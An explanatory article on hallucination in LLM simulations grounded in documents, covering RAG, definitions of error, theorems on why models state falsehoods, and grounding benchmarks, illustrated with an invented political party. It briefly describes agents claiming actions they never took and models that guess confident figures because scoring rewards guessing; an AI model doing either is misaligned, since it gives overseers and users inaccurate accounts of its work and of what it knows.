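# Hallucination and unreliable behaviour in language-model simulations grounded in documents

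## Language-model simulations, hallucination and grounding in documents

An LLM simulation is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces the words or actions of a person, an organisation or another piece of software. Researchers use these simulations to survey artificial respondents, and companies use them to test products on artificial customers. Because an LLM will write something plausible about nearly anything, builders usually include a document in its input (an interview transcript, a party manifesto, a patient's case notes) and require the output to be based on it. This practice, called grounding, only partly works. Models still produce fluent statements that are false or that the document does not support. Researchers call both "hallucination", which makes the literature harder to follow.

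Three questions about a simulated statement need separate answers: whether the document supports it, whether it is true, and whether the simulation behaves like what it represents. The answers can differ even in very small cases.

### How a model produces text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model then assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

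A question to a chatbot goes through the same cycle. The program assembles the full input text, splits it into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. A neural network, with weights already fixed by training, takes in these lists and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program chooses either the likeliest token or, depending on a setting called temperature, a somewhat less likely one. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model produces "Charles" and then "Darwin". The answer is right because training made that continuation probable, not because any step in the cycle looked it up.

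The input text is called the prompt, and it normally opens with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the task or role. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. These windows have become very large. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens hold about 500 pages, and Claude Fable 5.2 takes a million tokens.

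A model can draw on knowledge from training, which is stored in its weights and which most papers call "parametric knowledge", and on in-context data, which is the text in the prompt at the time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt does not change the weights, and that the model loses anything it has learned from the prompt when the conversation ends.

### From a model to an agent

A bare model turns one text into a longer one. To have it play a political party through a campaign, a builder wraps it in an ordinary program that runs a loop. Take an invented party, the Harbour Party, fighting an election in 2018 on a manifesto of three sentences:

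- We will build 40,000 public homes over four years.
- A levy on empty second homes will pay for them.
- Ferry fares have doubled since 2010, and we will freeze them.

Each turn of the loop begins with an observation, such as a journalist's question. The program adds it to a stored record of events, then builds a prompt from the role instructions, the manifesto, the relevant part of the record and the new question. The model generates a continuation, and the program treats it as an action, such as a spoken reply, a vote or an email to another party. The program then carries out the action, adds it to the record and waits for the next observation.

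Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, write the memory update as $m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, where the new memory depends on the old memory, the action just taken and what the agent observed afterwards. When the memory is too long for the prompt, the program has to select from it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, describe the common rule, which scores every stored event for recency, relevance and importance, and retrieves the one with the highest weighted sum. The memory includes the model's own earlier output, so a figure the model invented can appear in a later prompt looking just like any other fact.

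An agent in a simulation is one such role. It is a language model with instructions, a record of events and a set of possible actions. The Harbour Party's agent, for example, may do nothing except talk. Other writers often use the word more broadly, or at least for different cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to systems that act in the world with limited human oversight, and Jurafsky and Martin apply it to an LLM that can call other programs.

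### What the agents stand for

Agents in these simulations represent four kinds of thing, each grounded in different documents. An individual is based on an interview transcript, survey answers or a biography, while an organisation may be based on a manifesto or policy statement. Simulated users and patients, used to test chatbots or give trainee doctors someone to question, are based on a task description or case notes. A model can also simulate a software environment, such as a booking system, by returning the messages the real system would return. Its documents are the system's rules, technical manual and current database contents.

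The origin of the document also matters. Wang and colleagues distinguish role profiles written by hand, profiles generated by another language model, and profiles taken from real data, such as the backgrounds of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running voter survey. Even when an agent follows a model-generated profile exactly, there is no real person for it to resemble.

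### How the document gets into the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the whole text into the model's context window, which is now easy for a manifesto or a two-hour interview. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing agents, described an advantage of this method even when context windows were smaller, because a search step breaks the information about a character into fragments. However, accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

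The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks the passages that enter the prompt. The program first divides the documents into passages and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. It does the same with the question $q$, and scores each passage $d$ by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{|q|\,|d|}$$

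It ranks the passages, puts the best $k$ of them into the prompt above the question, and adds an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question". In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin, with $R(q)$ for the retrieved passages, the model then generates each token $x_i$ with probability

$$p(x_i \mid R(q);\ \text{instruction};\ q;\ x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the answer so far.

The search results depend heavily on how the vectors are made. In the older method they are word counts, weighted so that words found in few passages count for more and words found in all of them count for nothing. Suppose the journalist asks, "What will the housing programme cost in 2019?" The only word this shares with the manifesto is "will", which occurs in all three sentences, so every sentence scores zero. The newer method uses embeddings, which are vectors from a language model that lie close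 together when meanings are similar. "Housing" is then near "homes" and "cost" near "pay", so the first two sentences should score highest. With $k = 2$, the program then leaves the ferry sentence out of the prompt. If the journalist goes on to ask about fares and the program does not search again, the agent may wrongly reply that the manifesto has nothing on the subject, because its prompt lacks that sentence.

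Either way, the agent is meant to copy from the text or infer from it, and to abstain when the text has nothing on the point by replying that the answer is not known or not in the document. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends prompts that explicitly allow the model to write "I don't know". It also recommends telling the model to extract exact quotations from long documents before starting the task, to look for a supporting quotation for each claim and delete any claim without one, and to use only the documents provided, not its general knowledge.

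These are requests, since the equation above has no term that forbids an unsupported token. The passages shift the probabilities, but the model still computes them using weights that carry everything it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin write that in the basic version of RAG, one gives an off-the-shelf model the passages and hopes that it picks out the useful ones. Models are especially weak at abstaining, because training and grading often reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

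### What counts as an error

Definitions of hallucination differ mainly in what they compare the output with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example in which the prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might well mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues therefore want anyone who counts hallucinations to specify a reference world (what is true for the purposes of the task), a view (how much of that world the model had access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). Each claim in the output is then true,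 false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

The "unknown" category is a problem for simulations. In another of their examples, a model invents a capital and a population for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The capital is false because the retrieved document rules it out, but the population is only unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination. A made-up budget figure for a party would often go uncounted for the same reason, although builders adopt grounding to prevent such inventions. Unsupported statements therefore need to be counted separately.

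The established labels "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are not much help here because their definitions conflict, and plainer words avoid that problem. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the terms were first used for particular text-generation tasks and later redefined. An extrinsic hallucination used to be a statement that a reader could not verify from the source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define it as a statement that does not fit the model's training data.

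Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination as a statement that conflicts with the facts of the world, which is to say a false statement. But a model can make a false statement without inventing anything. Bang and colleagues describe a model, with training data ending in September 2023, that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games have taken place. The answer is out of date but consistent with its training data.

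A statement is unsupported if the document neither states nor implies it, and it is a contradiction if it conflicts with the document. Either kind of statement can still be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example of a true contradiction, in which the prompt says Google was founded in 2001 and the model correctly answers 1998.

Role-play adds a fault that ordinary question answering lacks: the model can reveal knowledge its role should not have, even though that knowledge may be accurate. For example, a simulated patient names the diagnosis before any doctor has made it, or a party in one year's campaign refers to the next year's vote. This knowledge tends to come from training. Chen and colleagues note that role-playing models can draw on what they learned in training about well-known characters, as well as on the prompt.

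Finally, an agent may claim an action that it did not take, which Lin and colleagues call an execution hallucination. A checker needs the program's log of actions to catch this, because the grounding document cannot show whether the agent took the action. Many bad actions are not hallucinations. When an agent understands the situation correctly, Liu and colleagues class a poor choice of move as a planning error and ignoring the goal as a failure to follow instructions.

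### The missing budget figure

The journalist wants to know what the housing programme will cost in 2019, but the manifesto gives no figure. Researchers have built agents from real manifestos, but we use an invented party so that we can stipulate all the facts. In this example, the party's treasurer has an unpublished estimate of €900 million. Ferry fares have risen by 60% since 2010, so the manifesto is wrong about them. After the election, the party's coalition partners cut the programme to 25,000 homes, and newspaper reports of the cut are in the model's training data. The table lists things the agent might say during the interview.

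| Reply | Does the manifesto support it? | Is it true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our manifesto gives no cost for 2019." | Yes, by its silence | Yes | Correct abstention |
| "We plan 10,000 homes a year on average." | Yes, by division | Yes | Correct inference |
| "It will cost €900 million." | No | Yes | Unsupported |
| "It will cost €400 million." | No | No | Unsupported and false |
| "We will borrow the money." | No, it conflicts with the levy | No | Contradiction |
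| "Ferry fares have doubled since 2010." | Yes | No | Supported and false |
| "Our partners cut the plan to 25,000 homes." | No | Yes, but only later | Knowledge the role should not have |
| "I have just emailed you the costings." | No | No, the log shows no email | Claimed action |

A checker who has only the manifesto must give the two cost figures, €900 million and €400 million, the same mark. This seems right, because the model had no better grounds for one than for the other. To learn that one of them is true, the checker would need the treasurer's estimate. The first sentence supports an inference of 10,000 homes a year on average, but not of 10,000 homes in 2019.

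In the ferry fares example, grounding worked as intended, so the simulation repeated the document's mistake. That is a defect for a voter who wants to know the fares, but the answer is probably a good one for a political scientist who wants to know what the Harbour Party would say.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real person, group or system. An agent can have low fidelity even if it gives only replies of the first two kinds, which the manifesto fully supports. Suppose the real party's candidates hardly mentioned housing in 2018, talked about ferries at every stop, and answered questions about cost by attacking the government. The agent would be unlike them in nearly every respect, but showing this would require recordings of the candidates, since no comparison with the manifesto would reveal it.

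The agent might still be doing exactly what its builder asked. Specification compliance means doing what the written role instructions require, whether or not the result is realistic. If the instructions read "where the manifesto gives no figure, say so in one sentence", the dull agent complies fully. An agent that made up a figure of €400 million would break the instructions, though it might well sound more like a politician.

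## Mathematical results on why models state falsehoods

A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict a large body of text. (A second stage, post-training, turns the base model into a chatbot.)

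### Writing valid text and recognising it

The proof compares writing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. Writing is harder, because a model that writes statements also assigns a probability to every candidate statement, and anyone can use those probabilities to decide whether a statement is valid.

Take a finite set of plausible strings and split it into the valid ones, $\mathcal{V}$, and the errors, $\mathcal{E}$. The model gives each string $x$ a probability $\hat{p}(x)$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it places on $\mathcal{E}$. The training text contains no errors. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. To make the model take the test, mark a string as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and as an error otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$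 (for "Is-It-Valid") for the share of items that this rule gets wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta$$

The fraction is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives to them.

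The inequality follows from bounding the rule's two kinds of mistake. Each error the rule accepts has a model probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the total probability the model places on those errors. The share of valid training text it rejects is within $\delta$ of the model's total probability of strings below the threshold. These strings include both errors and valid strings, and the valid ones contribute at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Adding the two shares gives the bound.

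Suppose the model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The two valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", and $\delta$ is zero because no answer has a probability above the threshold. The bound is therefore $1 - 2/364$, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

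Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by some constant and rescaling would reduce the training loss, and a flexible network can make that simple adjustment. But a system that does not need to match the distribution of text can avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates but is a very poor model of language. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, a much narrower claim than the one people often take from this work.

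### Facts that appear once

The bound is strongest for facts without a pattern, such as people's birthdays. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the other answers, so knowing many people's birthdays does not help a model predict another person's.

For such facts the amount of unavoidable error depends on the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

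$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \delta \;-\; \frac{2}{m} \;-\; \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, then roughly a fifth of future draws will be items that the sample did not contain at all. The errors fall mainly on those missing facts, and the singletons indicate how many there are.

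Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, the formula's correction terms lower this minimum to about 18% with a hundred million examples and about 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to the minimum, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% for a hundred million examples.

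### Scoring that rewards guesses

Chatbots still hallucinate after post-training, which needs a separate explanation from the one for base models. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right therefore earns $c$ points on average, which is never less than the zero for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined are scored this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

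Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The average score for answering is then

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $c > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). At a confidence of 0.8, an answer earns $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average, so it is worth giving. At 0.7 it earns $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, and the model should abstain. They want this rule in the mainstream benchmarks, since one more specialised hallucination test would change little while the rest still reward guessing.

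The arithmetic is correct. The claim that chatbots keep guessing because developers pursue benchmark scores is plausible, but the evidence for it is the survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment.

The argument also applies to models with a search step. Kalai and colleagues accept that search and RAG reduce hallucinations. But when the search doesn't settle the question, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing. Search may also not prevent errors such as miscounting letters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

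### Errors on infinitely many inputs

Popular articles have cited another argument, from computability theory, as proof that nobody can stop hallucinations. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, restate and strengthen a theorem from 2024. There is a way to assign acceptable answers to inputs such that every possible language model, whatever its design or training data, errs on infinitely many inputs.

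The proof is a diagonal argument. Every model is a computer program and every program is a finite text, so one can put all possible models in a numbered list. One can also number all possible inputs. One can then define the truth so that any string is a correct answer to input $n$ unless one of models 1 to $n$ gives it. Some correct answers always remain, because there are infinitely many strings and the rule excludes at most $n$ of them. Each model is therefore wrong on the input that shares its number and on every later input. The list includes the program that always replies "I don't know", so that reply eventually counts as wrong too.

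Suzuki and colleagues then consider the probability of an error rather than the number of inputs that cause one. They prove that for any ground truth and any fixed distribution of questions, there is a training procedure that reduces the probability of an error below any chosen level. The training examples must be correct, numerous enough, and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions.

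Both results can hold because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose users pick the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, and a program fails on every number above 20. The program fails on infinitely many numbers, but users pick one of them only about once in a million tries.

Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability. That seems right, since a truth constructed to contradict every program doesn't explain why a simulated candidate invents a housing budget. But their positive theorem offers little reassurance. The procedure in the proof memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything else, and the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about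 $10^{57}$ strings of 40 characters. They acknowledge this, and offer the theorem as a rebuttal, not as an estimate of what real models need.

Whether an error rate is negligible also depends on how the model is used. An agent that errs in 1% of its replies, independently each time, has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 replies.

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, criticises the 2024 proof on different grounds. Real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many of them, and the proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Xu agrees that errors can become rare when the questions in use resemble the training data, but argues that nothing guarantees this in an open world. A useful system has to go beyond what it has memorised. For example, given "1+1=2" and "x\*2=x+x", it should be able to work out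 1\*2. But any system that applies known patterns to new cases will sometimes apply them wrongly, including a second model trained to detect the first one's errors. This argument, which applies the philosophical problem of induction to language models, is a good reason to distrust guarantees, but it does not provide an error rate.

### Limited storage

In the birthday example, the errors come from facts missing from the training data. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) remove that cause and find that errors remain. They assume a closed world, in which the model has seen every fact during training and every other claim counts as false. The facts are random and make up a tiny fraction of all plausible claims. The only obstacle is the model's limited memory for the facts.

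The model's task is to give each claim a confidence score $\hat{x}$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is $-\ln \hat{x}$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-\hat{x})$ on a non-fact, so confident mistakes cost the most. One might expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts or to give hesitant scores. Guo and Li prove that the most economical solution does neither. It gives every fact the same high score $x^*$, gives most non-facts a score of zero, and gives a fraction $q^*$ of the non-facts exactly the score $x^*$. The memory it needs for each fact is

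$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q^*} \text{ bits}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 facts among a billion plausible claims, and the model can use 10 bits of memory for each fact. Then $q^*$ is 1/1024, and nearly a million false claims get the same score as the thousand true ones. With 20 bits per fact, the number of such false claims drops to about 950. Loosely speaking, the model needs memory to distinguish the facts from all other claims, and a rough description that fits all the facts will also fit some other claims. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a stored set, saves memory in the same way. It never misses a stored item but sometimes accepts others.

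In the optimal solution, a confidence threshold therefore cannot filter out every hallucination without also rejecting the facts, because some false claims have the same score as the facts. More generally, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and reducing both takes more memory.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small networks trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some non-facts ended up in the same high-confidence region as the facts. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs). The information it used was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. Both experiments used recognition tasks with deliberately patternless data, so they don't directly show that the result applies to a chatbot's free text. The memory limit is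 realistic even for very large models, because their weights must also hold grammar, reasoning and everything else, which leaves only a share of their capacity for a particular set of facts.

### Certifying support instead of truth

If a model's confidence cannot separate true claims from false ones, a checker needs something outside the model. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proposes checking whether an answer stays within authorised evidence. Let $E$ be a set of documents that someone outside the model has approved, and let $E^*$ be everything that follows from them by permitted steps of reasoning. If $K(r)$ is the set of claims in an answer $r$, the answer is grounded when

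$$K(r) \subseteq E^*$$

A checker can apply this definition without knowing the truth. If the answer contains finitely many claims, and some procedure can always decide whether a claim belongs to $E^*$, the checker can certify the answer by testing each claim in turn.

A certificate of this kind is independent of truth, and Karpowicz proves that false statements can pass and true ones can be rejected. For example, it would pass the manifesto's mistake about ferry fares and reject the treasurer's correct estimate.

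The theorem assumes that a procedure already exists for deciding whether an ordinary sentence follows from a manifesto, which is the hard part. It also assumes that someone has divided the answer into separate claims. Karpowicz proves that a certifier able to handle every possible answer must in effect know everything the evidence entails, which suggests how much the theorem assumes.

Karpowicz also assumes that adding evidence can never invalidate an earlier conclusion. This assumption fails for some correct replies in simulations, such as the Harbour Party's abstention, "Our manifesto gives no cost for 2019", which a new page of costings would make false. To certify that reply, a builder would have to add to the evidence an explicit statement that the manifesto contains no such figure. Karpowicz acknowledges that reasoning in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion needs a more complex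 treatment.

The "impossibility" in the title refers to other theorems, which treat the parts of a network as bidders competing to shape the answer. The theorems concern whether a combined answer can be truthful, make the best use of the available knowledge, involve every relevant part, and avoid more confidence than the parts supplied. The first theorem applies only when all the parts compete over a shared fact, the second only when they disagree about the actual outcome, and the third depends on a bookkeeping rule that Karpowicz stipulates. In a toy network completing "The quick brown", the totals under this rule do not balance even though the top prediction, "fox", is correct. Dividing the network into parts differently changes the imbalance but not the output. Karpowicz states that the theorems do not prove any answer false, and the paper does not test them empirically. They are weak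 evidence about invented facts, but the certification idea does not depend on them.

### With the document in the prompt

Suppose the journalist asks the Harbour Party's agent how many public homes the party will build, and the manifesto in the prompt gives the number as 40,000. The bound for patternless facts does not apply here, because the prompt determines the answer. If the manifesto said 50,000, the right answer would be 50,000. A model can learn to copy from a supplied text without having seen this manifesto before. It also does not need to store the number in its weights, so storage is not the problem either. Guo and Li draw the same conclusion and give it as the reason RAG helps.

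The first inequality still holds, in a version for prompts, but telling valid answers from invalid ones is now easy, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can be close to zero and the guaranteed minimum error rate disappears. Errors can still occur. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors from models that fit the task poorly, and their example has the answer in the prompt. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", its prediction depends only on "out of", so it is the same for both prompts, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time.

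Modern models take in far more than two words, but a model that doesn't use the relevant sentence in a long prompt is limited in much the same way. The letter-counting mistakes also concerned a word in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly, so a better model can avoid this kind of error. Experiments are needed to find out how often it occurs with real documents, and what happens inside the network when a document conflicts with knowledge from training.

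Now the journalist asks what the programme will cost in 2019. The answer is again an arbitrary fact, and it was never in the training data, because the manifesto has no figure and the treasurer's estimate of €900 million is unpublished. The same problem arises if the manifesto contains the answer but the search step leaves that passage out of the prompt.

A calibrated base model answers such questions about as often as people in its training text do. Suppose candidates name a figure nine times out of ten, and a thousand figures are equally plausible. The model will then name a figure 90% of the time, and when it does, it will be right about once in a thousand. A prompt that includes an instruction to admit ignorance should lower the 90%, but none of the theorems determines by how much.

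Under right-or-wrong grading, this guess earns 0.001 points on average, which is still more than abstaining earns. With the penalty for $t = 0.75$, it loses about 3 points on average.

If the party is real, limited storage matters again, because the model may fill the gap from a compressed record of years of news coverage. If Guo and Li's result carries over, the model will state some of the false claims it draws from that record as confidently as the true ones. Not every gap is arbitrary. A party that taxes empty second homes probably has predictable views on rent control, which a model can often infer. These are the generalisations Xu refers to, which are often right but never guaranteed.

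The builder of a simulation also has to decide what belongs in $\mathcal{V}$, since the mathematics does not specify it. Any cost figure is an error if valid means supported by the manifesto, but the treasurer's figure is valid if it means true. Kalai and colleagues exempt fiction from the requirement that a chatbot avoid confident falsehoods, and role-play is at least partly fiction. If valid means what the party's real candidates would have said, an invented figure might count as valid and "I don't know" as an error. Judging that would require evidence about the candidates that is in neither the prompt nor the reply, and Kalai and colleagues note that their definition of an error does not cover such cases.

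## Tests of whether models keep to a supplied document

The theorems do not establish how often a model goes wrong when the document is in its prompt. Experimenters measure this by writing or altering the document, so they know what a reply based on it should contain. The results depend heavily on the situation. In tests from 2026, leading models followed a one-sentence document almost every time, but some models answered more than half of the questions for which the document lacked the key passage.

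### When the document holds the answer

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, tests the ordinary case, in which a long document contains the information needed to fulfil a request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. Human writers paired each document with an instruction to use only that document and a request that needs a long answer, such as a summary. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects including finance, medicine and law.

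Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each reply in two stages. They first check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole reply. They then check whether the reply answers the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a reply saying only that the company "faced challenges" is grounded but fails the second check.

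In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that follows leaderboards. GPT-5.2 has since had successors.

A model with more knowledge from training does not necessarily keep to a supplied document better. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the suite's test of trained-in knowledge (76.4% against 63.2%), but five points lower on grounding, at 69.0%.

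If a reply passes only when every claim in it is supported, a model can score near 75% even though far fewer than a quarter of its claims are unsupported. For example, a reply with 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being supported, passes only 67% of the time. This strict rule is probably the useful one for a simulated interview, since one invented budget figure can spoil a transcript.

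The judges' own errors are a bigger problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 replies. Their published rates imply that the raters found 68 replies ungrounded, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 35 of these and rejected 42 of the 252 grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, accepting 22 ungrounded replies and rejecting 69 grounded ones. Marking every reply as grounded would have agreed with the raters more often than either judge did, but would have missed all the ungrounded replies.

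If those error rates applied equally to every model, a model whose replies were all grounded would score about 78% on the first stage, and a model with no grounded replies would score about 42%. The rates evidently vary, since o3 scored below 42%, though the second stage also removes some replies. Still, a leading score of 76% may reflect the judges as much as the model.

Scores also can't be compared over time if the judges change. Google DeepMind (2024) reported 83.6% for an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash on the first version of the benchmark, which used the same prompts. One of the judges for that version was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which, with its original instructions, passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded replies in the later check.

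These scores also pool short and long documents, so they are little help to a builder deciding whether to paste in a whole interview. The other tests in this section mostly use short texts, some of them a single sentence. To measure the effect of length, a builder would need to ask the same question about documents of, say, two, fifty and two hundred pages that all contain the same key sentence, and to measure the effect of position, move that sentence within a document of fixed length. Anthropic's general warning that accuracy falls as the context window fills is a reason to run such tests on the actual documents, but it does not show how accurate a model will be on them.

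### When the document contradicts trained-in knowledge

Earlier experiments seemed to disagree on how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to differences in the documents. Longpre's group swapped names in existing passages, so the rest of each passage still fitted the original name, while Xie's group used fluent new text written around the false answer.

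Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a false sentence before each question. For example, one sentence names David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. A model that keeps to the false sentence gives a false answer, and the test counts that as following the context.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6% when there was nothing else in the prompt. In another version, the model first answered from memory, then received the sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%.

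In this second version, models were less likely to follow the false sentence when the true fact was well known. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact had appeared in a model's training data. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% of the most-viewed. The other four models showed the same tendency.

Agents in simulations are often in a similar position, because their earlier replies are in the record. Suppose the Harbour Party's agent tells a journalist that the party will build 50,000 homes, and the search step retrieves the manifesto's figure of 40,000 only for the next question. The agent may then be slower to accept the manifesto's figure than if it had seen that figure first. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used answers the models knew from training, not invented ones, but it is a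 good reason to retrieve the document before the first reply.

Instructions had an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, the models followed it nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document, and so repeated the planted falsehood, 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses harder documents than a blunt sentence placed directly before the question. The researchers took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the names, numbers and dates, following rules that kept each version coherent. For example, if an article gives numbers of dead and injured, they must still add up to the total casualties. This produced 1,200 questions on real documents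 and 12,000 on fictitious ones, with the same reasoning needed in both.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed with the replacements, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best over all the questions, but its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

The extra errors were rarely facts the model remembered about the real subject. Among wrong answers to reasoning questions on the fictitious documents, only 1.0% to 3.2% matched the real-world answer. Familiarity seems to help models work with a text in some less direct way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not explain. Using an invented party or patient in a simulation therefore does not remove the problem, because although the model has no real facts to fall back on, it reads the document slightly less well.

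Models did even worse when documents mixed real and invented facts. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. Another benchmark, from *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), includes 791 questions, each paired with an accurate passage and an altered one. Gemma-4-31B answered 85.5% correctly from the accurate passages but only 42.1% from the altered ones. That drop is far larger than any in MemoReason and is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect rates for single sentences. Answering from these passages may require more than copying, and a familiar subject with one changed fact may be the worst combination. A builder would create that combination by editing a real party's manifesto to try out a different policy.

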